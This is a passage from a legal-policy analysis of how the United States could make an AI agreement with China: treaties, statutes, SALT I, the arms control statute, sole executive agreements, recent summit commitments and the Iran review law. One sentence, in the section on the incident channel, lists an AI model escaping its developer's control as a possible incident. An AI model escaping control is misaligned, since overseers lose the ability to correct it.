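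With such a law in place, the agreement itself would need only a simple majority in the Senate. Trump could pass one with every Republican, six Democrats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The next Democratic president could pass one without any Republican votes if the Senate's membership were the same. But the 60 senators needed for the fast-track law would have to give up their right to filibuster a deal before seeing it. They would probably demand strict objectives in return, and an obvious one is a ban on trading away AI chips.

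Congress could offer a president this bargain but probably could not impose it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, holds that a president may forgo the fast track and pursue different aims. It also objects to laws that dictate the time, scope or objectives of negotiations. One federal appeals court agreed in a case about a law ordering the secretary of state to negotiate a convention protecting sea turtles. The superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar could meet the same objection because it mandates the pursuit of international bans. Congress has continued to pass such mandates, and presidents have sometimes signed them without complaint.

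### Can a statute replace a treaty?

The Constitution describes one way of making treaties. If bare majorities of both houses could produce the same result, a minority of senators would lose the protection of the two-thirds rule. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, argued on similar grounds in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995) that the treaty procedure is exclusive.

Tribe was answering Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, who had argued in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995) that Americans changed the rule in the 1940s without formally amending the Constitution. After the First World War, the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and many people blamed the two-thirds requirement. In May 1945 the House voted 288 to 88 for an amendment that would have let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never passed it, but that summer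 both houses approved American membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by statute. Ackerman and Golove concluded that this procedure and the treaty process had since become interchangeable. Tribe held that the Constitution changes only through formal amendment, and the 1945 proposal was never adopted.

Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, took interchangeability further in *Treaties' End* (2008), recommending that the United States use statutes for nearly everything it now does by treaty. Statutes involve both houses, can take effect in domestic law at once and, in her view, make agreements harder for a president to abandon. If she is right about the last point, a congressional-executive agreement is both easier to adopt than a treaty and more durable, an exception to the usual trade-off.

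In *Laws as Treaties?* (2001), Berkeley law professor John Yoo argued that international agreements should take the form of statutes where the Constitution gives Congress power to legislate, as it does for trade. He thought treaties were still necessary for subjects outside Congress's powers and for some subjects, such as arms control, where the president also has strong powers. Presidents have mostly divided agreements this way, though past practice can't prove that the Constitution requires it.

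The executive branch has sided with the view that congressional-executive agreements are interchangeable with treaties. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called their constitutionality "firmly established" in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996). It cited laws of the 1790s that authorized foreign loans and postal arrangements, and the annexation of Texas and Hawaii. The office was advising a White House that benefited from this conclusion, but the historical examples it cited are real.

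Courts have done little to settle the matter. The Made in the USA Foundation and the steelworkers' union sued to void NAFTA because the Senate had never consented to it by a two-thirds vote. The trial court upheld the agreement. In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether NAFTA was valid. It held that what counts as a treaty needing Senate consent is a political question, at least for commercial agreements like NAFTA. Another court could therefore still decide a case about an arms agreement, but judges are usually even more reluctant to intervene in military matters.

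### Trade powers and defense powers

Several of the best arguments for approving trade agreements by a majority of both houses apply only to trade, and not to subjects such as missile limits. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and set tariffs, and it requires revenue bills to begin in the House. A trade treaty approved only by the Senate would bypass the House on subjects that the Constitution assigns partly to it, and some members of Congress contend that a free trade agreement can be approved only by statute.

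For arms limits, the Office of Legal Counsel relied on other powers of Congress. Congress can declare war, and a declaration can end a treaty. Congress can also make peace by statute, as it did with Germany in 1921 after the Senate refused the Treaty of Versailles. The office inferred that Congress could also authorize agreements that make peace more likely, including arms control agreements. Finally, it cited the power to provide for the common defense, which the Supreme Court had accepted in 1937 as a basis for laws about the Panama Canal, including one authorizing an agreement to acquire the land.

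The office was less confident about arms agreements than about trade. It called the argument based on the war power "at least arguable" and described the one based on the common defense in similar terms. Its conclusion relied heavily on what Congress and earlier presidents had done.

A cap on private AI training is closer to trade regulation than to arms control. AI companies sell products across state and national borders, so Congress could limit their training runs under its commerce powers even without an agreement with China. Under Yoo's test, a statute would probably be enough. Developers would also have less reason to sue. One might persuade a court that the president should have used a treaty, but the domestic cap in the same statute would probably survive as an ordinary regulation of commerce.

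Other parts of a deal like MIRI's, such as its international council and its provision for military strikes, are more vulnerable to Tribe's objection. In 1994 Tribe thought the agreement creating the World Trade Organization (WTO) needed to be a treaty because of its effects on American sovereignty. The WTO could authorize trade retaliation, which is much milder than a military strike.

### SALT I: one treaty and one joint resolution

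The most important arms control precedent came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began in November 1969. On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement capped long-range missile forces on land and on submarines for five years, and both countries promised not to build new silos for land-based missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

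Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a treaty and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which has the same force as an ordinary statute. In its letter recommending this, the State Department (1972) explained that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply while the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did.

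The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously on July 21. The full Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on August 3 by 88 to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. On August 18 the House passed the resolution on the Interim Agreement by 330 to 7 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*, 1972).

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State who supported high defense spending, objected that the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. The administration answered that American advantages in multiple warheads, bombers and overseas bases made up the difference. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied, according to a news report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He meant that a technical lead might disappear while the gap in numbers remained.

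Jackson first considered a proposal to cancel the agreement if the Soviet Union continued its buildup. He dropped it, and the administration eventually accepted a milder amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate adopted the amendment on September 14 by 56 to 35, according to Voteview, and the House accepted the Senate's version of the resolution on September 25 by 308 to 4. Nixon signed the resolution on September 30, and the agreement took effect on October 3, a little over four months after the Moscow signing, compared with ten months for New START.

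Jackson's amendment did not change the agreement with Moscow, so the Soviet Union had nothing to accept or reject. The amendment still influenced the next negotiation, and in 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings as the basis for a second treaty. Congress could treat an AI agreement the same way, approving a first cap while demanding, for instance, that any later one cover Chinese military data centers. An amendment that changed the first cap would have to be renegotiated with China.

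SALT I is weak evidence that the majority route can secure an arms limit that would fail as a treaty. Only two senators had voted against the ABM Treaty, so there is little reason to think that a treaty on offensive missiles would have failed. Nixon's choice brought in the House, but a determined minority of senators could still have blocked the agreement, because ending a filibuster in 1972 took two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate lowered the requirement to 60 votes in 1975. No president has yet used a statute to pass a major arms limit that more than a third of the Senate opposed.

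Later presidents did not build on the precedent. In February 1979, the White House announced that the next SALT agreement would go to the Senate as a treaty (Carter, 1979, *Strategic Arms Limitation White House Statement*). The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances of approval before the Senate voted. Congress approved by statute American participation in an early-warning system in the Sinai in 1975 and in a peacekeeping force there in 1981, but neither of these military commitments limited American weapons.

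### The statute on arms limits

Congress has written the choice between a treaty and a statute into law. The provision is part of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 and is now found at 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b). It forbids action under that act "or any other Act" that would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses a treaty or Congress authorizes the action by "further affirmative legislation".

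The original wording covered any obligation to disarm or to limit the armed forces or armaments, regardless of military significance. Congress added a test of military significance in 1994, and the wording was unchanged as of March 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation*.

Executive branch lawyers have read the section as letting the president choose between the two forms. In 1988 a State Department lawyer wrote that neither the act nor the Constitution specified which form the president must use, but noted that every significant arms agreement of the preceding decades except the Interim Agreement had gone to the Senate as a treaty. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel cited the same section as evidence that Congress regarded legislation as a real alternative to a treaty.

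They have also read the prohibition narrowly. In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet government agreed to do nothing that the two SALT agreements would forbid while the agreements awaited approval. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty and ICBM* concluded that this did not violate the 1961 act. A president could rely on that opinion to order a similar pause in a military AI program while Congress considered an agreement. Such an order would bind the armed forces but not private developers.

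Senators have tried to block the statutory route. In the mid-1970s the Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution declaring that significant military commitments belonged in treaties. When the Senate consented to arms treaties in the early 1990s, it declared that it intended to approve militarily significant limits only as treaties. In March 2002 Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the committee's senior Democrat and Republican, insisted that George W. Bush submit a planned nuclear agreement with Russia as a treaty. Bush did so, and the Senate approved it 95 to 0. None of this repealed the second exception in section 2573(b), but a president who used it for weapons would probably face resistance from the committee as well as from the agreement's opponents.

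The section might not apply to a president who acts without a statute. Until 1994 it covered action under "any other law", but it now covers action under any other "Act", which normally means a statute. A president could therefore argue that an agreement based purely on constitutional powers falls outside it. Senators could answer that this reading would make the section nearly useless, because those are the agreements Congress would most want to stop. The section more clearly leaves out political commitments, because it covers only actions that would "obligate" the United States.

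Whether the act applies to an AI agreement depends largely on what counts as an armament, a term the act does not define. Its U.S. Code definition of arms control covers "armed forces and armaments of all kinds", but even that broad wording requires an armament. Another section, on information that agencies must give the State Department, mentions "technology with potential military application". That suggests Congress did not consider every technology with military uses an armament.

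A cap that applied only to private companies would therefore probably fall outside section 2573(b), because a commercial language model belongs to the company and is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The best contrary argument is that a cap on the companies would limit the military indirectly, since the armed forces increasingly depend on commercial AI. But the same reasoning would cover limits on steel, fuel or satellites, and a court would probably want clearer words from Congress before reading the section so broadly.

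MIRI's draft is a harder case because its cap would apply to the government too. The Defense Department could not train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP for any purpose, including planning operations or controlling drones. If larger models gave a military advantages, the cap would significantly limit the armed forces, and the president would need a treaty or a statute. A military exemption would largely avoid the problem, but China would be unlikely to accept one unless it got the same exemption. The agreement would then leave out the uses of AI that each government fears most from the other.

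The section applies most clearly to a binding agreement that directly limits military AI. A ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval would restrict armaments, and it would be militarily significant if either country had planned to rely on them. The case is less clear for a binding promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, because it restricts how the United States uses its forces without reducing them, and American commanders say they already work that way. An agreement to exchange test results or set up a hotline would not limit any forces.

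Where section 2573(b) does apply, the word "affirmative" means that Congress would have to pass a law authorizing the limit. A review law that merely gave Congress time to object would not satisfy the section unless it also authorized the limit.

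## Commitments the president makes alone

A president can offer China a sole executive agreement or a political commitment without asking Congress for approval. A sole executive agreement requires a constitutional power that covers its subject, while a political commitment requires little authority because it is not legally binding. The United States and China have so far used only political commitments on AI.

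### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Executive agreements are common, but few rest on the president's powers alone. The study prepared for the Foreign Relations Committee cites a count of international agreements made from 1946 to 1972. Only 5.5 percent rested solely on executive authority, 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, and the rest were treaties. The Supreme Court has ruled on only a few sole executive agreements, and most of those cases were about old debts and seized property.

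Two of them grew out of Franklin Roosevelt's recognition of the Soviet Union in November 1933. As part of the deal, the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims to Russian assets there, including the property of companies it had nationalized. One of those companies had deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker, and the US government sued his executors for it. The lower courts ruled against the government because New York's public policy opposed confiscation. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court reversed them. It held that recognition and the transfer of claims were parts of a single transaction, which the president could make without the Senate, and that state policy could not override it.

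*United States v. Pink* (1942) concerned the same Soviet transfer. New York's insurance superintendent held the remaining assets of a Russian insurer's local branch, and foreign creditors wanted them. The Court ranked the federal government's claim ahead of theirs and described settling such claims as a "modest implied power" of the president.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) went further, because the president had interfered with an American company's lawsuit against Iran. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, claimed that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant, and it had obtained a court order tying up Iranian assets. The Court found that an emergency powers statute let the president cancel that order. It upheld the suspension of the lawsuit because Congress had long accepted such claims settlements. Presidents had made at least ten since 1952, including one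 with China for $80 million, and Congress had set up a procedure for distributing the proceeds. The firm could also take its claim to a new international tribunal. But the Court said it was not deciding that the president had a general power to settle claims.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), a president's agreement with Germany overrode a state law that regulated business. California required insurers operating in the state to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany on a foundation, funded with 10 billion marks, to compensate victims of the Nazi regime, and had promised to urge American courts and states to leave claims to it. The agreement did not expressly displace state law, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that California's law had to give way because it interfered with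 the president's policy.

### Whether those cases reach a training cap

A government lawyer could draw from these four cases the fairly broad principle that presidents can make binding agreements without Congress, and that those agreements can override state law and change the rights of private companies. The lawyer might then argue that if the president may suspend an engineering firm's lawsuit to end a hostage crisis, the president may also suspend a training run to prevent a catastrophe.

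The president would have difficulty imposing a training cap alone because it would create a new duty for companies. In all four cases, the president dealt with claims or property left over from a revolution, a war or a diplomatic crisis, and AI developers have no claims against China for the president to settle. None of the agreements required an American company to stop a lawful activity at home or set penalties for continuing.

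The Supreme Court has also discouraged extending these cases. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) arose after George W. Bush directed state courts to comply with an international judgment about Mexican nationals on death row. The government relied on the claims settlement cases, but the Court answered that they involved "a narrow set of circumstances" supported by a long practice that Congress had accepted. Bush was enforcing a judgment under a treaty, so the case did not decide what a sole executive agreement can do. But the Court's reasoning would make it harder for a president to defend using one to regulate AI companies.

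The closest precedent is *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce a 1948 agreement between Canada and the United States. The agreement allowed Canadian seed potatoes into the United States only if importers promised not to let them be sold as food. A Virginia importer sold a shipment to a grocery chain, and the US government sued. The court held that the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress, and that the president had bypassed a procedure Congress had set for restricting farm imports. The Supreme Court affirmed the result two years later on a narrower ground, so the appeals court's reasoning has limited weight. That reasoning still fits a cap on AI training fairly well, and the case for the president acting alone may be weaker there, because many training runs take place entirely inside the United States, while the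 potatoes crossed a border.

If Congress has passed no statute on AI training limits, the president would have a stronger position than in the potato case, because the agreement would not contradict one. The president would then be in Jackson's "zone of twilight" and could argue that an emergency justified acting before Congress did. That argument could fail, since Truman lost *Youngstown* in the middle of a war. A court would probably hold that a sole executive agreement cannot, by itself, cap private training.

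That ruling might take a long time. *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs*, an Executive Functions commentary on presidential power, cites *Learning Resources*, in which Trump lost at the Supreme Court over tariffs. The tariffs had a huge effect worldwide before the Court ruled. An AI company that obeyed an unlawful cap for a year would lose that year's lead even if it eventually won in court.

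A sole executive agreement is much safer legally when it covers the government's own conduct. The president could agree to notify Beijing about the federal government's training runs, exchange unclassified test results, or keep humans in charge of certain weapons. A limit that significantly reduced American forces would raise a separate question under the 1961 arms control statute. Under *Garamendi*, a court might well set aside a state AI law that required an American company to publish Chinese safety data the president had promised to keep confidential.

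### Why presidents prefer promises that do not bind

A president who only wants to state an intention can mostly do so without finding legal authority for it. In the early 1970s, the State Department persuaded Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group objected that the president had bypassed the trade laws. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), a federal appeals court ruled that the president needed no authority from Congress to seek unenforceable promises.

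A president could use a similar method for AI. The leading American developers could announce that they intended to stay below some level of compute, Chinese developers could do the same, and the two presidents could welcome both statements. That would avoid the main problem with a sole executive agreement, because the government would not be imposing the limit, but any company could change its mind at any time.

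Political commitments are attractive for other reasons. Negotiators can finish one during a summit, revise it as the technology changes, and leave the hardest terms vague. The president avoids losing a vote in the Senate. Either government can abandon the promise without violating international law, which makes both more willing to make it.

To study how presidents use these powers, law professors Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith sued the State Department for the memoranda it had sent Congress with thousands of binding agreements between 1989 and 2017. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020) describes the serious failures they found in both reporting and publication. Some of the statutes that officials cited gave no plausible authority for the agreement. The law required officials to name their legal authority, but often nobody outside the executive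 branch could check it.

For their second study, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), they built two databases with over 3,000 documents in total, one of joint statements and communiqués and the other of more formal non-binding agreements. They concluded that non-binding agreements had become more common and that presidents had used them for some of their most consequential deals. No office in the executive branch had kept a central record, so the true number must be higher than 3,000, and nobody can measure the growth precisely.

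The Constitution and statutes place some limits on executive agreements. Executive Functions finds no real constitutional constraints on non-binding agreements and only "very selective and undemanding" statutory ones. The main statute is the Case-Zablocki Act.

### What Congress gets to see

As passed in 1972, the act covered only binding agreements and gave the executive branch 60 days to report them. The amendments of December 2022, which took effect in September 2023, added important non-binding instruments and the monthly schedule. They also require the State Department to publish most of the reported texts on its website within 120 days after they take effect, with exceptions including classified material. If these rules had been in force earlier, much of what Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith had to obtain from the government would have been public.

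The amended act still leaves several gaps that matter for AI:

- The executive branch judges for itself whether a non-binding instrument is significant enough to report. The leaders of the foreign affairs committees can ask for a report, but only about an instrument they know exists.
- The exemption for military and intelligence instruments probably covers the most sensitive promises about AI.
- The act is designed around texts. If two presidents reach an understanding aloud and nobody writes it down, there is little to send.
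- Congress usually learns of an agreement after the president has made it. The act does not delay the agreement or give Congress a vote on it.

At the September 2026 summit, the US and Chinese armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If the Pentagon signed that memorandum as a non-binding document and included rules for AI-controlled drones or ships, it could reasonably argue that the military exemption freed it from any duty to report the memorandum under the act.

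### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The two governments have announced AI understandings at four meetings since 2024.

| Meeting | Subject | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | One sentence that both presidents affirmed |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | No agreed text |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Two separate statements with similar wording |
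| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | None |

All four are best classified as political commitments. Under international law, a commitment is binding if the governments intended to be bound, and a document's title does not settle that. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. Washington and Beijing have published no signed text on AI, and no terms on when an obligation would begin or how a government could withdraw. They have presented their understandings as summit results.

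Before Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023, there were rumors of a deal to ban AI from weapons, including drones and nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2023). The presidents agreed only that their experts should talk. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* rates the results of the talks as modest.

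Accounts of what went wrong in Geneva differ. Brookings blames a mismatch between the technical experts the United States sent and the political and foreign policy officials China sent. Asia Society thinks the problem was that generalists from diplomatic and White House offices ran the channel without agencies that had both technical skill and authority. The official list of delegations fits neither account perfectly, since China's delegation included its science, industry and internet regulators. The channel did not continue after the change of administration in 2025.

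In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments show no sign of disagreeing about those words. Brookings argues that the presidents negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and that neither made his restraint conditional on the other's. Each government already thought the policy was sensible, so the promise was easy to give and probably changed very little about how either country controlled its weapons.

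After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the two governments. The White House made no matching announcement, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent informally confirmed the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings reports that Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol is narrower than a general dialogue, and without an agreed text nobody could tell which description was right.

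The same thing happened with the summit as a whole. Both governments claimed to have agreed on stability, but they meant different things by it. Liu compares their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity".

**Washington, September 2026.** This time both governments published accounts, with similar wording. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It said the next exchange would take place by November and also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version, the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's list, has the same three elements.

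The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in the name they use. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change Trump had been pushing for. China's list, published two days after the leaders met, uses "AI" throughout. The term itself matters little, but the mismatch shows how two governments can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they agreed.

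Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what notice each government had to give the other. An incident might include a model escaping its developer's control, a cyberattack by AI agents, or only something that looked like the start of a war. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The AI item on China's own list does not include that promise.

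**Shenzhen, November 2026.** The most ambitious of the four commitments is also the least documented. The presidents met on November 19, and Bessent described their agreement on CNBC the next day. His wording varied, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

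If the promise requires humans to take part in any military decision, it could rule out a ship's defenses firing automatically at incoming missiles, or a drone choosing its own target. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, both weapons could remain in use, and the armed forces would have to change very little.

China's account does not settle the question. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents as Xi's proposal that the two countries work together so that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. The same account does record an agreement on an action plan for the wider relationship. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More than a week later, neither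 government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, and China may have chosen not to publicize it. But a future American official who wanted to know what the United States had promised would have only a television interview to consult.

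### Is this a good way to start?

Brookings makes the fullest case for keeping the talks modest. It proposes regular meetings where officials and technical experts would share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Neither government would adopt a safeguard in exchange for a concession. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action. Red lines might come later, once the two governments had built some trust.

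Others want the same dialogue to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones in the United States. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a way to manage crises, with red lines for acts such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. Brookings considers both ideas too ambitious for now.

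Starting with a political commitment is compatible with any of these aims. Even the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch, which ends in binding caps, begins with a joint declaration. Talks can produce shared definitions and contacts between the two governments, and negotiators would need both before they could write an enforceable agreement. There is little reason to delay the first talks until 67 senators support a treaty.

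The objection to these commitments is that the next president can ignore them. On the day of the Woodside meeting, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that nothing Xi told Biden would be "binding on the next two presidents", so the United States needed laws. He and Representative Ted Lieu were promoting a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. The Geneva channel supports his point, since it did not outlast the administration that created it. Executive Functions gives larger examples, including the 2015 Iran deal, which took 20 months to negotiate and lasted about two and a half years.

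A binding executive agreement would not necessarily solve this problem. The Paris climate agreement is binding under international law, yet the United States has joined it twice and left it twice since 2016. Obama first joined without a vote in the Senate or the House, and the legal obligation did not replace the political support that a vote would have required.

Some political commitments last. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 is not legally binding, but later presidents have broadly kept the position on Taiwan that Nixon set out in it. The nuclear statement from Lima also lasted beyond Biden's presidency. In 2026, after the Geneva talks had ended, Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China. Both commitments lasted because the two governments continued to find them useful.

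Promises that require a government to give something up have a worse record. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating it. The agreement may have helped for a while, but it could not remove the incentive to steal.

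A training cap would resemble the hacking agreement more than the nuclear statement. Neither president gains by letting a computer start a nuclear war, whatever the other does. A cap would require each country to give up more capable models, and each would gain most by cheating while the other complied. A political commitment could prepare for a cap by settling definitions and testing whether the incident channel works. If nothing else held American companies and the Chinese government to the cap, the commitment would probably fail the first time either country believed it was falling behind.

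## Review after signing: the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act

A president who makes a political commitment can usually begin carrying it out the same day. Congress made an exception for agreements on Iran's nuclear program in 2015, when it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA). The act requires the president to send Congress any such agreement and to keep certain sanctions in force while members review it.

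INARA shows how much control a review law gives Congress over a promise that does not need a congressional vote, although it does not cover AI or China. Barack Obama followed the law's review procedure in 2015, and 42 senators were enough to save his deal with Iran. In 2026 Donald Trump sent Congress the text of a new deal and eased oil sanctions four days later, well before the review period ended.

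### Which deals the act covers

INARA covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" that includes the United States or commits it to act, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". It also covers annexes, side agreements, technical understandings and implementing documents, no matter when the governments made them. A president therefore cannot avoid review by making a political commitment instead of a binding agreement. This was a change in 2015, when the Case-Zablocki Act still covered only binding agreements.

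The definition is less clear about how closely a deal must relate to the nuclear program. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) considers a deal in which Iran promises only to negotiate later on limits to uranium enrichment. A president could plausibly argue that such an "agreement to agree" falls outside the act, though Congress may have meant to include it.

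Another gap appeared in 2021, when Joe Biden was trying to revive Obama's deal, which Trump had left in 2018. It was unclear whether rejoining the deal required a new review. Jonas and Davidson (2022), in *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing*, thought Biden's lawyers would probably argue that rejoining an old agreement did not create a new one, so the 2015 review still counted. But Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that Iran's violations had changed the deal. Biden never rejoined it, so nobody had to settle the question.

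### What the president must send

Within five calendar days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress three things:

- the agreement, with all its annexes and related materials;
- an assessment by the secretary of state of how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance;
- the president's own certification that the agreement meets American non-proliferation goals, does not jeopardize the common defense, and ensures that the nuclear activities it permits will not serve a weapons program.

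In the assessment, the secretary must assume that Iran could hide violations by every means the agreement does not expressly prohibit. The secretary must also judge whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has the access, money, staff and authority to do its part. Most of the assessment is unclassified, but an annex summarizes the secret intelligence.

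By signing the certification, the president vouches for claims that critics can later check. A president who has negotiated a vague deal will find the certification hard to sign.

### The freeze on sanctions relief

Congress has 30 calendar days to review the agreement after the president submits it. The act allowed 60 days for an agreement submitted between July 10 and September 7, 2015, because members would be away in August. As Jonas and Davidson point out, the act has no such extension for later years. If a president submitted a deal at the start of any other August recess, most of the 30 days would pass while members were away.

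Until the review ends, the president may not waive, suspend, reduce or refrain from applying statutory sanctions on Iran under the agreement. This ban applies even before the president sends the agreement to Congress. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the ban continues for 12 days while the president decides whether to veto it, and for 10 more days after a veto while Congress tries to override it. With 5 days to submit the agreement and 30 days for review, the ban can therefore last up to 57 days after a deal, or 87 days under the 60-day review that applied in 2015.

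This delay was the main thing Congress gained. Several sanctions laws already let the president waive penalties when a waiver was found to serve the national interest. Without INARA, Obama could have used those waivers as soon as he had a deal.

The freeze covers only sanctions relief. The act expressly allows an agreement to begin without a vote in Congress, so a president could carry out other promises, such as withdrawing warships, during the review.

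Congress can respond to the agreement in three ways:

1. If it enacts a resolution of approval, the president can begin sanctions relief without waiting for the review period to end.
2. If it enacts a resolution of disapproval, the president cannot provide relief under the agreement. The agreement itself remains valid, according to the Congressional Research Service.
3. If it enacts neither, relief can begin when the period ends.

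Approval and inaction lead to nearly the same result, so a president who expects a divided Congress has little reason to ask for a vote.

### Why the president can veto a disapproval

Congress could not have given a simple majority of its members the final decision, because the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). That device let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without involving the president.

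Jagdish Rai Chadha overstayed his US student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but in 1975 the House of Representatives reversed the suspension under a statute that let either house of Congress do so by resolution. The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by seven to two. It held that when Congress acts to change the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature, both houses must pass the measure and the president must have a chance to veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that this reasoning would invalidate nearly 200 other statutory provisions.

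A disapproval under INARA would take away a power that the sanctions laws give the president, so under *Chadha* it has to be a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who has just made a deal will almost certainly do so. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can save the deal.

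The filibuster makes disapproval harder still. A resolution of disapproval follows the ordinary rules, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so 41 senators can stop it from reaching the president. *Congress Must Review Iran MOU* (2026), a paper by JINSA, a Washington group that works on American and Israeli security, describes the disapproval vote as expedited, a mistake other commentators have also made. INARA's expedited procedures apply only to a later bill restoring sanctions.

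| Procedure | Votes that let a deal go ahead |
|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators |
| Statute approving the deal | 60 senators to end a filibuster, and 218 representatives |
| Review law, with a filibuster | 41 senators |
| Review law, after a veto | 34 senators or 146 representatives |

*These figures assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.*

John Yoo called INARA "a bizarre inversion of the Treaty Clause", according to the Center for American Progress' *Executive Power and the Role of Congress*. Under INARA, the 34 votes that would defeat a treaty in the Senate are instead enough to save a deal, by sustaining the president's veto. If Congress passed a similar law for AI agreements, the 44 Republicans in the Senate from January 2027 could protect a deal of Trump's without Democratic help, since a filibuster takes 41 senators and sustaining a veto takes 34.

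The power to disapprove also adds little, because Congress could already pass a law reimposing sanctions, subject to the president's veto. INARA mainly adds the documents and the delay, along with the reports and special procedure that apply once a deal is under way.

### Compliance reports and the snapback bill

After the review period, the president must decide at least every 90 days whether to certify four things: that Iran is carrying out the agreement fully and verifiably, that it has no uncured material breach, that it has done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons program, and that suspending sanctions is both proportionate to the steps Iran has taken and vital to American security.

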